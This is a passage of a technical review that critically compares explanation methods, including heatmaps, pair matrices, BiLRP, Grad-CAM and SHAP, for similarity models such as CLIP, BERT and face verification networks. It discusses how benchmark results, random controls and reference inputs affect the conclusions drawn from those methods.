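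The comparison did not include per-input heatmaps, although they would have been easy to add. Multiplying each digit's score in one heatmap by each digit's score in the other gives a 6 × 6 table. If both heatmaps are exact and the sequences have k matches, with no digit in more than one match, the table spreads the score evenly over k² pairs. Only k of those pairs are correct, so the table's cosine similarity with the truth is 1/√k.

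| Matches | Uniform table | Product of two exact heatmaps | Exact pair matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The heatmaps lose nothing when there is a single match, but with four matches they are closer to the uniform table than to the right answer. The published test only ranks methods for making pair matrices. Running this comparison on the trained network would have directly measured the failure of first-order maps.

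The test also assumes that the network and the hand-written model should have the same explanation because they give the same outputs, but their outputs match only on inputs that represent digits. Hessian × Product depends on derivatives, which describe how the network responds to tiny changes that no digit would produce, and training does little to control these responses. Some of the negative entries that the test counts as errors could therefore accurately describe the network's derivatives.

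### The same test with nouns

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) extended the idea to sentences in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used text encoder, to count the nouns and proper nouns that two sentences have in common. BiLRP's pair matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true matches. Hessian × Product scored 0.62, below the 0.67 for simply comparing the embeddings of individual tokens. The token comparison takes no account of the task, since it links identical words whether or not they are nouns.

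The large gap between BiLRP and Hessian × Product has a different cause here than in the digit test. Vasileiou and Eberle use the plain relevance rule (γ = 0) for most layers. Their version of BiLRP differs from Hessian × Product because it treats attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants, as Ali and colleagues proposed, and handles BERT's activation function differently. These corrections can also improve a single heatmap, so the increase from 0.62 to 0.81 isn't evidence that pair matrices are better than heatmaps.

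The true matches are also a less reliable standard here, because the network's count was typically off by almost one (its mean squared error on test sentences was 0.87). Even a perfect explanation of what the network computed might therefore not score 1.

Vasileiou and Eberle ran a second test on ordinary similarity models, this time with a random control. They added up each token's interaction scores, then rebuilt a sentence by inserting its tokens in order from highest total to lowest. After each step, they measured the distance between the partial sentence's embedding and the full sentence's. BiLRP's order reduced this distance fastest across the models and datasets they tried.

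This is a good result for BiLRP, but the totals are row sums, so information about individual token pairs is lost before the test begins. The measured distance doesn't involve the partner sentence either. A method can therefore score well by identifying the tokens that contribute most to one sentence's embedding, which an ordinary LRP heatmap could also do.

### Finding the bird

Zhu and colleagues compared their overall maps with Grad-CAM on CUB, a collection of more than 10,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They kept the part of each heatmap above a threshold and drew a box around its largest connected region. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the bird's true box was more than half the area the two boxes covered together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes at six of their seven thresholds.

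| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM without normalisation | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 14.5 | 21.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.4 | 9.4 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 47.0 | 45.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 48.3 | 28.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 9.1 |

The headline results are each method's best score: 50.6% for the decomposition, 48.3% for Grad-CAM without normalisation and 16.7% for ordinary Grad-CAM. Taking Grad-CAM's gradient from the dot product instead of the cosine removes nearly all of the decomposition's advantage, which supports the earlier explanation of how normalisation scatters the map.

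The remaining lead of 2.4 points is much less secure. Zhu and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same photographs they used for the final score. This is a minor problem because there were only seven thresholds to choose from, and a shared threshold would be unfair because the maps spread their values differently. The wide spacing of the thresholds matters more. A parabola through each method's best score and its two neighbours peaks at about 51% for both, so a finer search might leave no difference.

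At the lowest threshold, all three methods score about 17%, probably because almost the whole photograph passes the threshold. The box would then cover nearly the full picture and be correct only for birds that fill more than half of it. If so, ordinary Grad-CAM's best score was no higher than a method would get by always drawing the box around the whole photograph.

A box in the middle of the picture would be a harder baseline to beat. Photographers tend to put the bird near the centre, and a central box covering half the picture could be correct for centred birds whose boxes cover between a quarter and nearly all of the picture. Zhu and colleagues don't report this control, so we can't tell how much of the 50.6% requires a heatmap.

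Zhu and colleagues list a score of 41.0% for CAM, the classifier heatmap that Grad-CAM generalises, but that number comes from the original CAM paper, which used a different network trained to classify. They also trained two metric-learning networks with different losses and applied the same heatmap method to both, using the version that includes the bias term. The maps found the bird in 52.1% of training photographs for one network and 39.9% for the other, although both networks retrieved the right species about 83% of the time. Changing the network alone can therefore shift the score by 12 points, which is more than the decomposition's lead of less than 10 points over CAM.

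The network whose maps located more birds also retrieved the right species more often on new photographs, 65.5% of the time against 60.6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such maps to diagnose models. This is reasonable, but it means they use the same score to evaluate the explanation in one experiment and the network in another.

Even a perfect score would not show that a map had located what made the two photographs match. The bird's box is the same whichever second photograph the network is given, so a map that didn't depend on the second photograph could still pass. An accurate map might also fail. If the photographs matched because of the beaks, it would mark only a small spot on the head, and a box around that spot would overlap too little with the bird's box.

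Zhu and colleagues also showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of photographs of the same species, with each method's top 2% of pixels highlighted, and asked which method was more reasonable. More than 60% of the ratings called the decomposition clearly more reasonable than ordinary Grad-CAM. When it was compared with Grad-CAM without normalisation, 41.1% of the ratings favoured the decomposition and 25.2% favoured Grad-CAM. With about 360 ratings per comparison, this difference is probably not due to chance, though ratings from the same worker aren't independent.

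The workers could see the birds but not the network's calculation, so they could judge only whether a map marked parts that a person would compare. If the network relied on the branch behind the bird, an accurate map would look unreasonable to them. Hamilton and colleagues chose not to run such a study because people may also prefer compact or smooth maps, whether or not they are accurate.

### Two scores called faithfulness

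Hamilton and colleagues tested both heatmaps and pair matrices, on pairs of photographs that share a type of object. Their results might appear to settle the question of which kind is better, because both get a score called "faithfulness". But the two scores come from different procedures:

- For a heatmap, they blur the 30% of pixels that it ranks highest in one image and record how far the cosine similarity falls.
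- For a pair matrix, they take the outline of an object in one image and use the matrix to find the corresponding pixels in the other. They hide everything else in both images and record the similarity that remains.

The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The last column, which they call inefficiency, is the gap between the sum of a heatmap's scores and the change in similarity that the sum should equal.

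| Method | Heatmap: fall in similarity | Pair matrix: remaining similarity | Heatmap: error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.16 | – | 0.00 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Sliding square | 0.11 | 0.74 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.08 | – | 14.9 |
| Decomposition by location | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Zheng and colleagues' maps | 0.04 | – | – |

The decomposition by location scores 0.07 as a heatmap and 0.74 as a pair matrix. These scores are on unrelated scales, so the difference isn't a tenfold improvement. One is the similarity lost after hiding the important parts, and the other is the similarity left after hiding everything else.

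The second-order scores are also hard to interpret on their own. All methods that returned pair matrices for ResNet-50 scored between 0.74 and 0.77. If the object is small, most of both images is hidden, and the network might give them a high similarity score for that reason alone. Hiding a random part of the same size would show how much of the 0.74 depends on the matrix. An ordinary heatmap of the second image would be another useful control, because it marks the same pixels whichever object the user selects in the first.

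Among the heatmaps, those by Zheng and colleagues did worst on all four networks, which fits the earlier calculation that their weights hardly change with the partner. The two SHAP methods, which estimate Shapley values by replacing regions with a blurred copy, were at or near the top. The test favoured them somewhat because it replaces regions in the same way, with the same size of blur. This advantage was probably small, since LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking, scored almost as well despite filling the hidden regions with the average colour.

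Hamilton and colleagues also ran the heatmap test on CUB, using a ResNet-50 trained for metric learning. Partition SHAP's map lowered the similarity by 0.49, the decomposition's by 0.17 and Grad-CAM's by 0.14. The decomposition found three times as many birds as Grad-CAM in Zhu and colleagues' test, but here it was only slightly better at finding pixels that affect the score. The networks and other details differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that how well a method finds the bird is a poor guide to how well it explains the similarity.

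Grad-CAM's total was off by 14.9 on one network, although a cosine can't change by more than 2. On the other three networks, the error was 12.8, 4.2 and 0.46. These errors rule out reading Grad-CAM's scores as shares of the similarity. They matter less to someone who only looks at the colours, because software rescales those anyway. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's total was about 30 times further off than the decomposition's, yet blurring Grad-CAM's top pixels lowered the similarity slightly more than blurring the decomposition's. Kernel SHAP's totals were exact because the method forces its scores to add up, so their accuracy isn't a finding about the network.

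### Comparing maps with chance

A random map is the simplest comparison method, and it can change how the other results look. Moeller and colleagues included one when they tested their pair scores for CLIP. They kept the caption fixed, removed image patches in order of importance, and measured the area under the similarity curve. A smaller area means the method found the influential patches sooner. They used two CLIP models, one trained by OpenAI and one trained on the LAION dataset and then fine-tuned.

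| Method | LAION model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 65.9 | 16.3 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.4 | 20.3 |
| Random order | 85.0 | 20.5 |
| Token–patch products, hidden layer | 88.9 | 20.9 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.4 | 21.0 |
| Token–patch products, output layer | 101.4 | 24.0 |

Three of the four comparison methods did worse than a random order on both models, and InteractionLIME was barely better. Beating these established methods therefore adds little evidence for the new method. The main evidence is that its area is 20 to 22% smaller than a random order's, which is a solid improvement.

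When Moeller and colleagues removed words from the caption instead of patches from the image, InteractionLIME did slightly better than their own method on the LAION model, with an area of 4.05 against 4.32. Random removal scored 7.52. InteractionLIME's code wasn't available, so they had to write their own version, which could partly explain its poor results on images. When a method does worse than random, the patches it ranks highest affect the similarity less than average, so reversing its ranking might beat chance.

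All four comparison methods return pair scores, and first-order maps appear only in the example figure mentioned earlier. The deletion test needs only one score per patch and follows an earlier study of first-order methods for CLIP, so it could also have been run on ordinary heatmaps. Adding those methods to the table would have shown whether the row sums of the new pair matrices are better heatmaps than the usual ones, though it would not have tested the pairs themselves.

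Random controls are just as informative in face verification. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between photographs of the same person while either removing the regions a map ranked as most important or gradually revealing them. On the standard LFW collection, random maps scored 0.658 on both tests. The two scores have to be nearly equal because revealing a random 30% of a face leaves the same kind of picture as removing a random 70%.

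A gradient map called xSSAB scored 0.481 on removal, where lower is better, and 0.660 on revealing regions, where higher is better. It was clearly better than chance on one test and no better on the other. A masking method called xFace averaged much better scores of 0.282 and 0.787. On some pairs, however, its scores fell to about the level of chance, even though it ran the network 2,260 times for each map. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that the map for a particular match is reliable.

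Ozturk and colleagues' own network, which calculates similarity from small patches of the face, got the best scores, 0.199 and 0.822. But their random control used ArcFace, the conventional network that xSSAB and xFace explained. Removing part of a face may affect a patch-based network differently, whichever map is used. Without a random control for that network, we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from better explanations.

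Without a control, even the ranking of methods can be hard to trust. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, introduced CorrRISE, which hides random parts of a face and correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score. They measured how quickly verification accuracy fell as they removed the highlighted pixels. On LFW, CorrRISE scored 23.3 and xFace 35.2 (lower is better).

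A year later, the same researchers repeated the comparison to test a new gradient method. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) reported 24.5 for CorrRISE and 25.7 for xFace, so the earlier lead of almost 12 points had shrunk to about 1. This time they blurred every map before scoring it, because the scattered points in gradient maps would otherwise put those maps at a disadvantage. The trained network and some of the code had also changed, so the blur may not explain the whole shift. Either way, the scoring set-up mattered more than the difference between the two methods.

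The blur may also explain why the two groups' results for xSSAB differ so much. In the 2024 comparison, it scored 84.5 for revealing regions, close to the best score of 86.8, while Ozturk and colleagues found it no better than chance on their version of the test. Neither paper by Lu and colleagues includes a random map, so we don't know whether 84.5 is a good score.

Random maps are still a fairly weak baseline for faces. The photographs in these tests are cropped to the face, and Ozturk and colleagues found that the most important regions were usually the eyes and nose. A fixed map that marks everyone's eyes and nose might do well even though it uses no information about the pair. Beating that map would be better evidence that a method explains why two particular photographs matched.

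### Checks that the map depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. The "Saliency" method from the digit test would fail this check because its formula contains no weights.

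Lu and colleagues applied the check to CorrRISE in their 2023 paper. They were concerned that a method might highlight the centre of every face, which would look plausible whatever the network did. CorrRISE's maps highlighted recognisable parts of the face when the network was trained, but became meaningless patterns when it had random weights.

This check rules out the simplest kind of failure, but CorrRISE was always likely to pass because it uses only the similarity scores that the network returns and has nothing else to draw a face from. The check would be harder for Grad-CAM or Gradient × Input to pass, because they multiply by activations or pixel values and can trace the outlines in a picture even when the weights are random. Lu and colleagues show the results as pictures and only for their own method, so the experiment doesn't help rank CorrRISE against the others.

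Another useful test for a similarity model is to change the other input in the pair. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one, then measured the pair scores between the new word and the original object in the image. The scores fell in 95.2% of cases in a set of 100 hand-written examples, and in 74.1% in a larger set of captions generated from templates. Because both captions are ordinary sentences, this test avoids a common objection to deletion tests, that pictures with missing patches look unlike anything the model saw in training.

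A similar test could be run on per-input maps, and some, such as Zheng and colleagues' maps of matching pairs, would probably do poorly. But a map can pass both checks and still not show which regions match. Row sums normally change when the network's weights or the partner's embedding change, because they depend on both. A stricter check would be to rearrange the partner's regions without changing its embedding, as with images B, C and D in the earlier pooling example. Any heatmap of A would fail that check.

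## Reference inputs and the effect of one input alone

A heatmap or pair matrix explains the difference between the score the model gave and the score it would have given for some reference input. A value of 0.05 for the dog in a photograph means that the dog adds 0.05 to the score compared with a black or blurred patch in its place. A different replacement can change the map, and it can change how much of the score a pair matrix accounts for.

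### Splitting a score into four parts

Take a photograph a and a caption b, with a black image r and an empty caption s as their reference inputs. The score f(a, b) is then the sum of four parts:

- The constant is f(r, s).
- The main effect of the photograph is f(a, s) − f(r, s).
- The main effect of the caption is f(r, b) − f(r, s).
- The interaction is f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s).

Suppose the photograph and caption score 0.32. The black image scores 0.19 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.15 with the empty caption, and the two reference inputs score 0.12 with each other. The constant is 0.12, the main effects are 0.03 for the photograph and 0.07 for the caption, and the interaction is 0.10.

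The entries of the pair matrix that Moeller and colleagues compute for CLIP add up to the interaction, so here they would account for 0.10 of the 0.32. A heatmap of the photograph, with the caption held fixed, adds up to f(a, b) − f(r, b) = 0.13, which is the photograph's main effect plus the interaction. The caption's heatmap adds up to 0.17. Both heatmaps include the interaction, so together they total 0.30, although the score is only 0.20 above the constant.

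If the score is a dot product of an image embedding φ(a) and a text embedding ψ(b), the interaction simplifies to

[φ(a) − φ(r)] · [ψ(b) − ψ(s)].

This multiplies the changes in the two embeddings from their values at the reference inputs. The photograph's main effect is [φ(a) − φ(r)] · ψ(s), which is zero if the empty caption's embedding is the zero vector. The same formulas work for cosine similarity if φ and ψ are the embeddings scaled to length one.

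A main effect can have its own heatmap. Running integrated gradients on the photograph paired with the empty caption shows which regions raise the score without the real caption. Subtracting this map from the ordinary heatmap leaves the row sums of the pair matrix.

### Blank inputs that aren't neutral

Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a row of padding tokens as reference inputs. They assume that all three terms containing a reference input are close to zero, which would make the pair matrix sum to roughly the full score, but they don't report those terms' values.

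Biases are one reason for doubt, because a ReLU encoder with biases usually doesn't turn an all-zero input into the zero vector, as one without them does. In the earlier example with a bias of 1, the interaction made up only 2 of the score of 6.

Cosine similarity adds another problem because it is undefined at the zero vector. Any other reference embedding is scaled to length one, like the embedding of a real photograph, and its cosine with itself is 1. This matters when both inputs go through the same encoder. Moeller and colleagues, for example, also use their method to compare two images, and if both images have the same black reference input, the constant is exactly 1.

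Embeddings may also all have a component along the same direction. If every image and caption embedding has length one and this component is 0.4, it adds 0.16 to every cosine, including those for the black image.

In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) compared several nearly empty images with 1,000 classes. They used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, to compare each image with descriptions of the classes, such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", and DINOv3, an image-only encoder, to compare it with the average embedding of each class's photographs. The table shows the average cosines.

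| Image | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.189 | −0.015 |
| White | 0.176 | −0.036 |
| White with random coloured dots | 0.138 | −0.020 |
| Dense random noise | 0.156 | −0.002 |
| White with optimised dots | 0.331 | 0.537 |
| Photographs of the right class | 0.267 | 0.580 |

In OpenCLIP, the black image scores about 70% as high as a photograph of the right class. If an empty caption scored about the same with the photograph as with the black image, the interaction would be 0.267 − 0.189 ≈ 0.08, less than a third of the photograph's score. In DINOv3, the black image is much closer to neutral, although its cosine with itself is still 1.

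Gupta and colleagues made the optimised images by starting from a white canvas and repeatedly changing one colour value of one pixel at random, keeping the change only if it raised the similarity to a chosen class. After 50,000 attempts, they had changed about 0.3% of the values. The result looked like a blank page with a few coloured dots, but OpenCLIP ranked the chosen class first out of 1,000 in 94% of cases.

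These images show what is possible but not how a plain black image behaves. The same number of random dots scored below the white canvas in OpenCLIP and ranked the chosen class no better than chance. The effect is also fragile, since mild JPEG compression reduced the share ranked first from 94% to 14% in a test on 64 classes. An accidental reference input is therefore very unlikely to resemble a spaniel this strongly. The plain black image's score of 0.189 is the more relevant warning for anyone computing a pair matrix.

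### Making the reference input score zero

In 2023, Möller and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the reference input's embedding from every embedding, as described earlier. A footnote in their paper expands the new dot product. For embeddings x and y and a reference embedding c,

(x − c) · (y − c) = x·y − x·c − c·y + c·c.

The right-hand side is the interaction formula again, so before any retraining, the shifted model's score is only the interaction part of the original model's score, without the main effects or the constant. The pair matrix is then complete, but for the shifted model rather than the original. Another drawback of switching to a dot product was that a sentence's similarity to itself was no longer always 1.

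*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) brought back cosine similarity. The shift itself then did little harm to the predictions. The shifted model reached a rank correlation of 87.5 with human similarity ratings, against 87.8 for an unshifted model with the same training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

They allow cosine similarity because the numerical calculation gets close to the reference input but never reaches it, so it never divides by zero. This reasoning is incomplete because cosine ignores length, so it doesn't approach zero as an embedding shrinks. The entries add up to the cosine only if the calculation also holds both embedding lengths at their final values, as in the frozen version discussed earlier.

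The same paper describes a method for unmodified models. This method omits the shift and gives an approximate result. The paper's example is a pair of sentences about a dog chasing a cat.

| | Shifted model | Unshifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the two sentences | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| First sentence with padding | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Second sentence with padding | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| Padding with padding | 0.000 | 0.987 |
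| Interaction | 0.696 | 1.609 |

The pair matrix of the unshifted model adds up to more than twice the score, and the main effects, −0.957 and −0.936, make up the difference. They are negative because the model gives two rows of padding almost identical embeddings, so replacing one of them with any real sentence sharply lowers the similarity. They don't mean that either sentence is bad for the match.

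Möller and colleagues checked how typical this was on a standard set of sentence pairs. About 86% of the similarities between a sentence and its padding were within 0.1 of zero, but the similarity between the two rows of padding was nearly always above 0.9. The entries of the matrix therefore add up to roughly the score plus 1. For two sentences that score 0.1, about 90% of the total comes from the similarity between the rows of padding, and we can't tell in advance which entries contain that share.

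The extra amount would be harmless if it did not change the order of the entries. To test this, they compared the unshifted model's matrices with exact ones from the shifted model. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 for explanations in terms of layer 11, close to the output, on sentences that scored above 0.75. For sentences that scored above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. The two methods did not agree for very dissimilar sentences.

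The two methods agreed more on the largest entries. The overlap between their top ten entries (the number they shared, divided by the number in either list) was 0.83 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 8. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the two trained models. Still, the claim by Opitz and colleagues in their survey that the approximation correlates "sufficiently" with the exact version seems fair only for late layers and fairly similar sentences.

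Anyone using the approximate method can measure how much of the score the pair matrix explains by computing the three terms with a reference input. These terms are ordinary similarity scores, so they take very little computation compared with the matrix. Publishing them with the matrix would let readers check this too.

### The guitar and its player

A reference input doesn't have to be neutral. Hamilton and colleagues use one photograph as the reference for another to explain why a search engine ranked the second one higher.

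As described earlier, they keep the query fixed and compute a Shapley value for each region of the retrieved image, with a background (their word for the reference input) in place of the hidden regions. With average pooling and a dot product, the value of region i out of n is

(1/n) p · (yᵢ − zᵢ),

where p is the query's pooled vector, yᵢ is the vector of region i in the retrieved image, and zᵢ is the background's vector at the same location.

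In their example, the query and the best result both show a guitar player, and the second-best result shows a guitar. With no background, the map of the best result highlights the guitar. With the second-best result as the background, it highlights the player. Both maps are reasonable, because the first explains why the best result is similar to the query, and the second explains why it ranked above the second-best result, which also shows a guitar.

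In an invented example, the query's pooled vector is (3, 2). The best result has a guitar on the left, with vector (4, 0), and a player on the right, with vector (0, 3). The runner-up has the same guitar on the left and a blank wall on the right, with vector (0, 0).

| Background | Guitar | Player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Runner-up | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Runner-up, mirrored | 6 | −3 | 3 |

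The best result scores 9 and the runner-up scores 6, so the second map correctly divides up the difference of 3. In the last row, mirroring the runner-up doesn't change its score, but the map now credits the guitar and counts the player against the match. This happens because the formula subtracts the background location by location, so it compares the best result's guitar with a wall and its player with a guitar. This kind of map is easiest to trust when the two photographs have a similar layout.

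Hamilton and colleagues extend the formula to pairs of regions by giving the query a background too. If the query has the vector xᵢ at region i and its background has wᵢ there, the entry for regions i and j is (xᵢ − wᵢ) · (yⱼ − zⱼ) / n². Multiplying this out gives the same four terms as before, but for a single pair of regions. Neither formula is exact for cosine similarity, so Hamilton and colleagues estimate those values by sampling many combinations of visible regions.

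The blurred backgrounds in most of their tests look more natural than a black patch, but they keep the photograph's colours and rough layout. If two pieces of jewellery match mainly because both are golden, blurring one of them may barely change the score, and the map could fail to show that colour matters. A grey background would remove the gold, but it would also make the picture look less natural.

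### When one input matters by itself

Pair matrices leave out main effects, which is a serious objection to relying on them alone. For example, some photographs may score well with almost any caption, and a search engine will rank them higher as a result.

When a search engine ranks photographs for one caption, the photographs' main effects can change the order, but the constant and the caption's main effect can't, because they are the same for every photograph. The photograph in the first example had a main effect of 0.03 and an interaction of 0.10, and its total score was 0.32. Another photograph with a main effect of 0.08 and an interaction of 0.06 would score 0.33 and rank above it, even though it matches the caption less well. Their pair matrices would add up to 0.10 and 0.06, which suggests the opposite order.

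Main effects also depend on the reference input. A main effect measured with padding tokens as the reference caption is hard to interpret because padding isn't a real search query. The average embedding of many real captions might be a better reference. The photograph's main effect would then be how much higher it scores than the black image with captions in general, which might be useful to a search company. The bias terms that Zhu and colleagues include in one version of their heatmaps are also main effects, but they come from the network's weights, so they don't necessarily measure this.

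FIxLIP, the method from Baniecki and colleagues, keeps the main effects as well as the pair scores. They tested it against other methods on 1,000 captioned images, using insertion and deletion curves. For each possible number of visible patches and words, they used the explanation to predict which combination would score highest and which would score lowest, then ran CLIP on both. A good explanation produces a large gap between the two actual scores, while a random one produces no gap on average.

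FIxLIP did well on this test, while the method from Moeller and colleagues, which Baniecki and colleagues call XCLIP, did poorly. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because XCLIP scores only pairs of a patch and a word, so it omits main effects and pairs within each input.

Suppose one patch has a main effect of 0.06 and adds 0.02 through its pairs with the caption, while another has no main effect and adds 0.04 through its pairs. A method with only pair scores would rank the second patch higher, even though removing it lowers the score by 0.04 and removing the first lowers it by 0.08.

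The test doesn't isolate main effects, though, because XCLIP also lacks the pairs within each input, and either omission could explain the result. FIxLIP has another advantage: it fits its scores to CLIP's responses to masked inputs, which the test also measures, while XCLIP uses gradients along a path from the reference inputs. On the pointing test described earlier, which counts only pairs of a word and a patch, XCLIP scored slightly higher than FIxLIP whenever the text named more than one object.

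FIxLIP's results also varied with how much of the input was visible during fitting. Fitting it mostly to inputs with about 70% of the patches and words visible improved its predictions when the test removed up to half of them, while fitting it to inputs with about 30% visible improved its predictions when the test removed more. A patch's main effect can therefore change even if the reference input stays the same, because the patch may contribute differently in a nearly complete picture than in a nearly empty one.

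A more direct test would be to refit FIxLIP twice on the same masked inputs, once without the main effects and once without the pairs within each input. If predictions got much worse only without the main effects, that would be good evidence that main effects explain XCLIP's poor result.

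## What per-input calculations can still deliver

A heatmap correctly shows which parts of an input raise its similarity to a particular partner. People often use heatmaps to answer a broader question, but for some purposes this is enough. The calculations behind a heatmap also contain enough information to build a pair matrix, if the software combines them in a different order.

### Why the wrong candidate won

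Suppose a search engine ranks a wrong result above the right one, and an engineer wants to know which words of the query caused it. Both results are fixed, so the answer is one number per query word.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) study a case like this in *Is Reasoning Always Useful?*, using UME-R1-7B, an existing model that writes out reasoning about a query before embedding it. The reasoning raises the model's average score on a benchmark of 78 tasks from 61.7 to 64.5, but for 15.7% of queries, it brings the query closer to the correct candidate and even closer to the strongest wrong one.

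To see which words are responsible, they run integrated gradients on the reasoning tokens twice, once for the similarity to each candidate. The candidates' embeddings stay fixed, and the reference input has padding in place of the reasoning. Each token's score is then

uᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻,

where aᵢ⁺ is its contribution to the similarity with the correct candidate and aᵢ⁻ its contribution to the similarity with the wrong one. Integrated gradients of a difference is the difference of the integrated gradients, so uᵢ is also the token's contribution to the margin between the two candidates. Apart from numerical error, the scores of all the tokens that vary add up to the change in the margin between the padded and the real version.

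In 44.1% of samples, the reasoning tokens had a negative total, meaning they favoured the wrong candidate. The five most influential tokens were also largely the same for both candidates. Their average overlap was 66.2% (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either list), roughly equivalent to sharing four of the five. In one example, about a chart of poverty in Mississippi, the influential words described a topic that both the right and wrong charts covered.

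Fan and colleagues then replaced the shared tokens with padding and ran the model again. The margin rose by 0.0027, about half of the 0.0056 that the reasoning adds on average. The similarity to the wrong candidate fell by 0.0018, so the similarity to the correct candidate must have risen by about 0.0009, even though the removed tokens were among the most influential for it. This is probably because the ranking of tokens by influence ignores signs, so a token that lowers both similarities also counts as shared. The experiment supports the claim that these tokens hurt the ranking of candidates, but it doesn't show that they were evidence for both.

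The method can't show which part of each chart a word matched. "Mississippi" might have matched the title of one and a label in the other. An engineer who only wants to change the reasoning doesn't need that detail. The calculation needs only the candidates' stored embeddings, while a pair matrix would require the charts themselves.

Even some findings from pair matrices need only the row sums. Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to compare two layers of VGG-16 on face photographs. The explanation covered little more than the eyes or nose at layer 31, the last before the classifier, but much more of the face at layer 17. They suspected that layer 31 had lost too much detail to identify people. Classifiers trained on each layer supported this, with an accuracy of 19% for layer 31 and 62% for layer 17 on a set of 605 people. A heatmap can also show how much of a face contributes, so it could have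 prompted the same test.

### Pairing the maps before adding them up

Gradient × Input on a similarity score returns row sums, as shown earlier. But the same method can produce the whole pair matrix if it explains each embedding coordinate separately. Eberle and colleagues prove that

HP(x, x′) = Σₘ GI(φₘ, x) ⊗ GI(φₘ, x′).

Here HP is the Hessian × Product matrix, and GI(φₘ, x) is an ordinary Gradient × Input map that treats embedding coordinate m as if it were a class score. The symbol ⊗ means the outer product, a table of the products of every entry in one list with every entry in the other. Each coordinate gives one table, and the tables add up to the pair matrix.

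The four images from the earlier pooling example show how this works. Each has a left and a right region, and these are their maps.

| Image | Coordinate 1 (left, right) | Coordinate 2 (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For A and B, coordinate 1 gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and coordinate 2 gives one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so left matches left and right matches right. For A and C, coordinate 1 gives rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and coordinate 2 gives rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so in the sum A's left matches C's right and A's right matches C's left. For A and D, every entry of the sum is 0.5.

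The ordinary heatmap of A starts from the same maps of A, but it loses the matches because it replaces each of the partner's maps with its total, which is 1 for B, C and D.

Adding up the scores within each patch or word before pairing gives the same total for each pair as adding them up afterwards, and it saves a lot of memory. For an image with 196 patches and an embedding of 512 numbers, only 196 × 512 = 100,352 values remain. None of them depends on the input the image is compared with, so a search company could compute them once per image and reuse them in every comparison, as it does with embeddings.

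BiLRP uses the same formula with LRP maps in place of Gradient × Input. The integrated Jacobians of Moeller and colleagues use it with integrated gradients. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses these Jacobians to predict where people look. Eberle and colleagues point out that other explanation methods could also be used in the formula, although the result would no longer be justified as a Taylor expansion. The matrix will still add up to the dot product if each map adds up to its coordinate's value.

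The quality of the matrix depends on the maps inside it. Moeller and colleagues show that Interaction-CAM, which ranked patches worse than a random order in the deletion test described earlier, is a special case of their own method. In their tests on COCO photographs with OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the highest score for a word lay inside the box around the object the word names 79.0% of the time for their method and 54.6% for Interaction-CAM.

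### One region of the partner at a time

Someone who wants to know what in a photograph matched the word "clock" needs only one column of the matrix. They can get it by replacing the caption's embedding with the part that comes from "clock", then computing an ordinary heatmap of the photograph for the dot product with that vector.

When an average-pooling network compares two photographs, each region contributes its vector divided by the number of regions to its photograph's embedding. These contributions give the point-specific map of Zhu and colleagues, which is exactly one column of the pair matrix. The calculation stays exact if a linear layer follows the pooling, though a bias in that layer adds terms that belong to no pair. For cosine similarity, the lengths of the two complete embeddings must stay fixed.

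In a nonlinear network, "the part that comes from a region" can mean different things. Take the small encoder max(0, x₁ − x₂) with the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1) again. The columns of its Hessian × Product matrix are (6, −2) and (−3, 1), which add up to the heatmap (3, −1). One might instead encode each feature of the partner alone, with the other set to zero. Feature 1 alone has the embedding 2, which gives the correct column (6, −2). Feature 2 alone has the embedding 0, so its map is all zeros and its negative effect disappears. The two maps add up to (6, −2) instead of (3, −1).

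Zhu and colleagues met this problem in practice when they searched for a chosen part of a face or a person. Cropping the picture to that part, or blacking out everything else, gave worse results than using the part's vector from the full picture. They think this is because an altered picture has a very different embedding from an ordinary one. The explanation is plausible, but they support it with example searches and don't measure an error rate.

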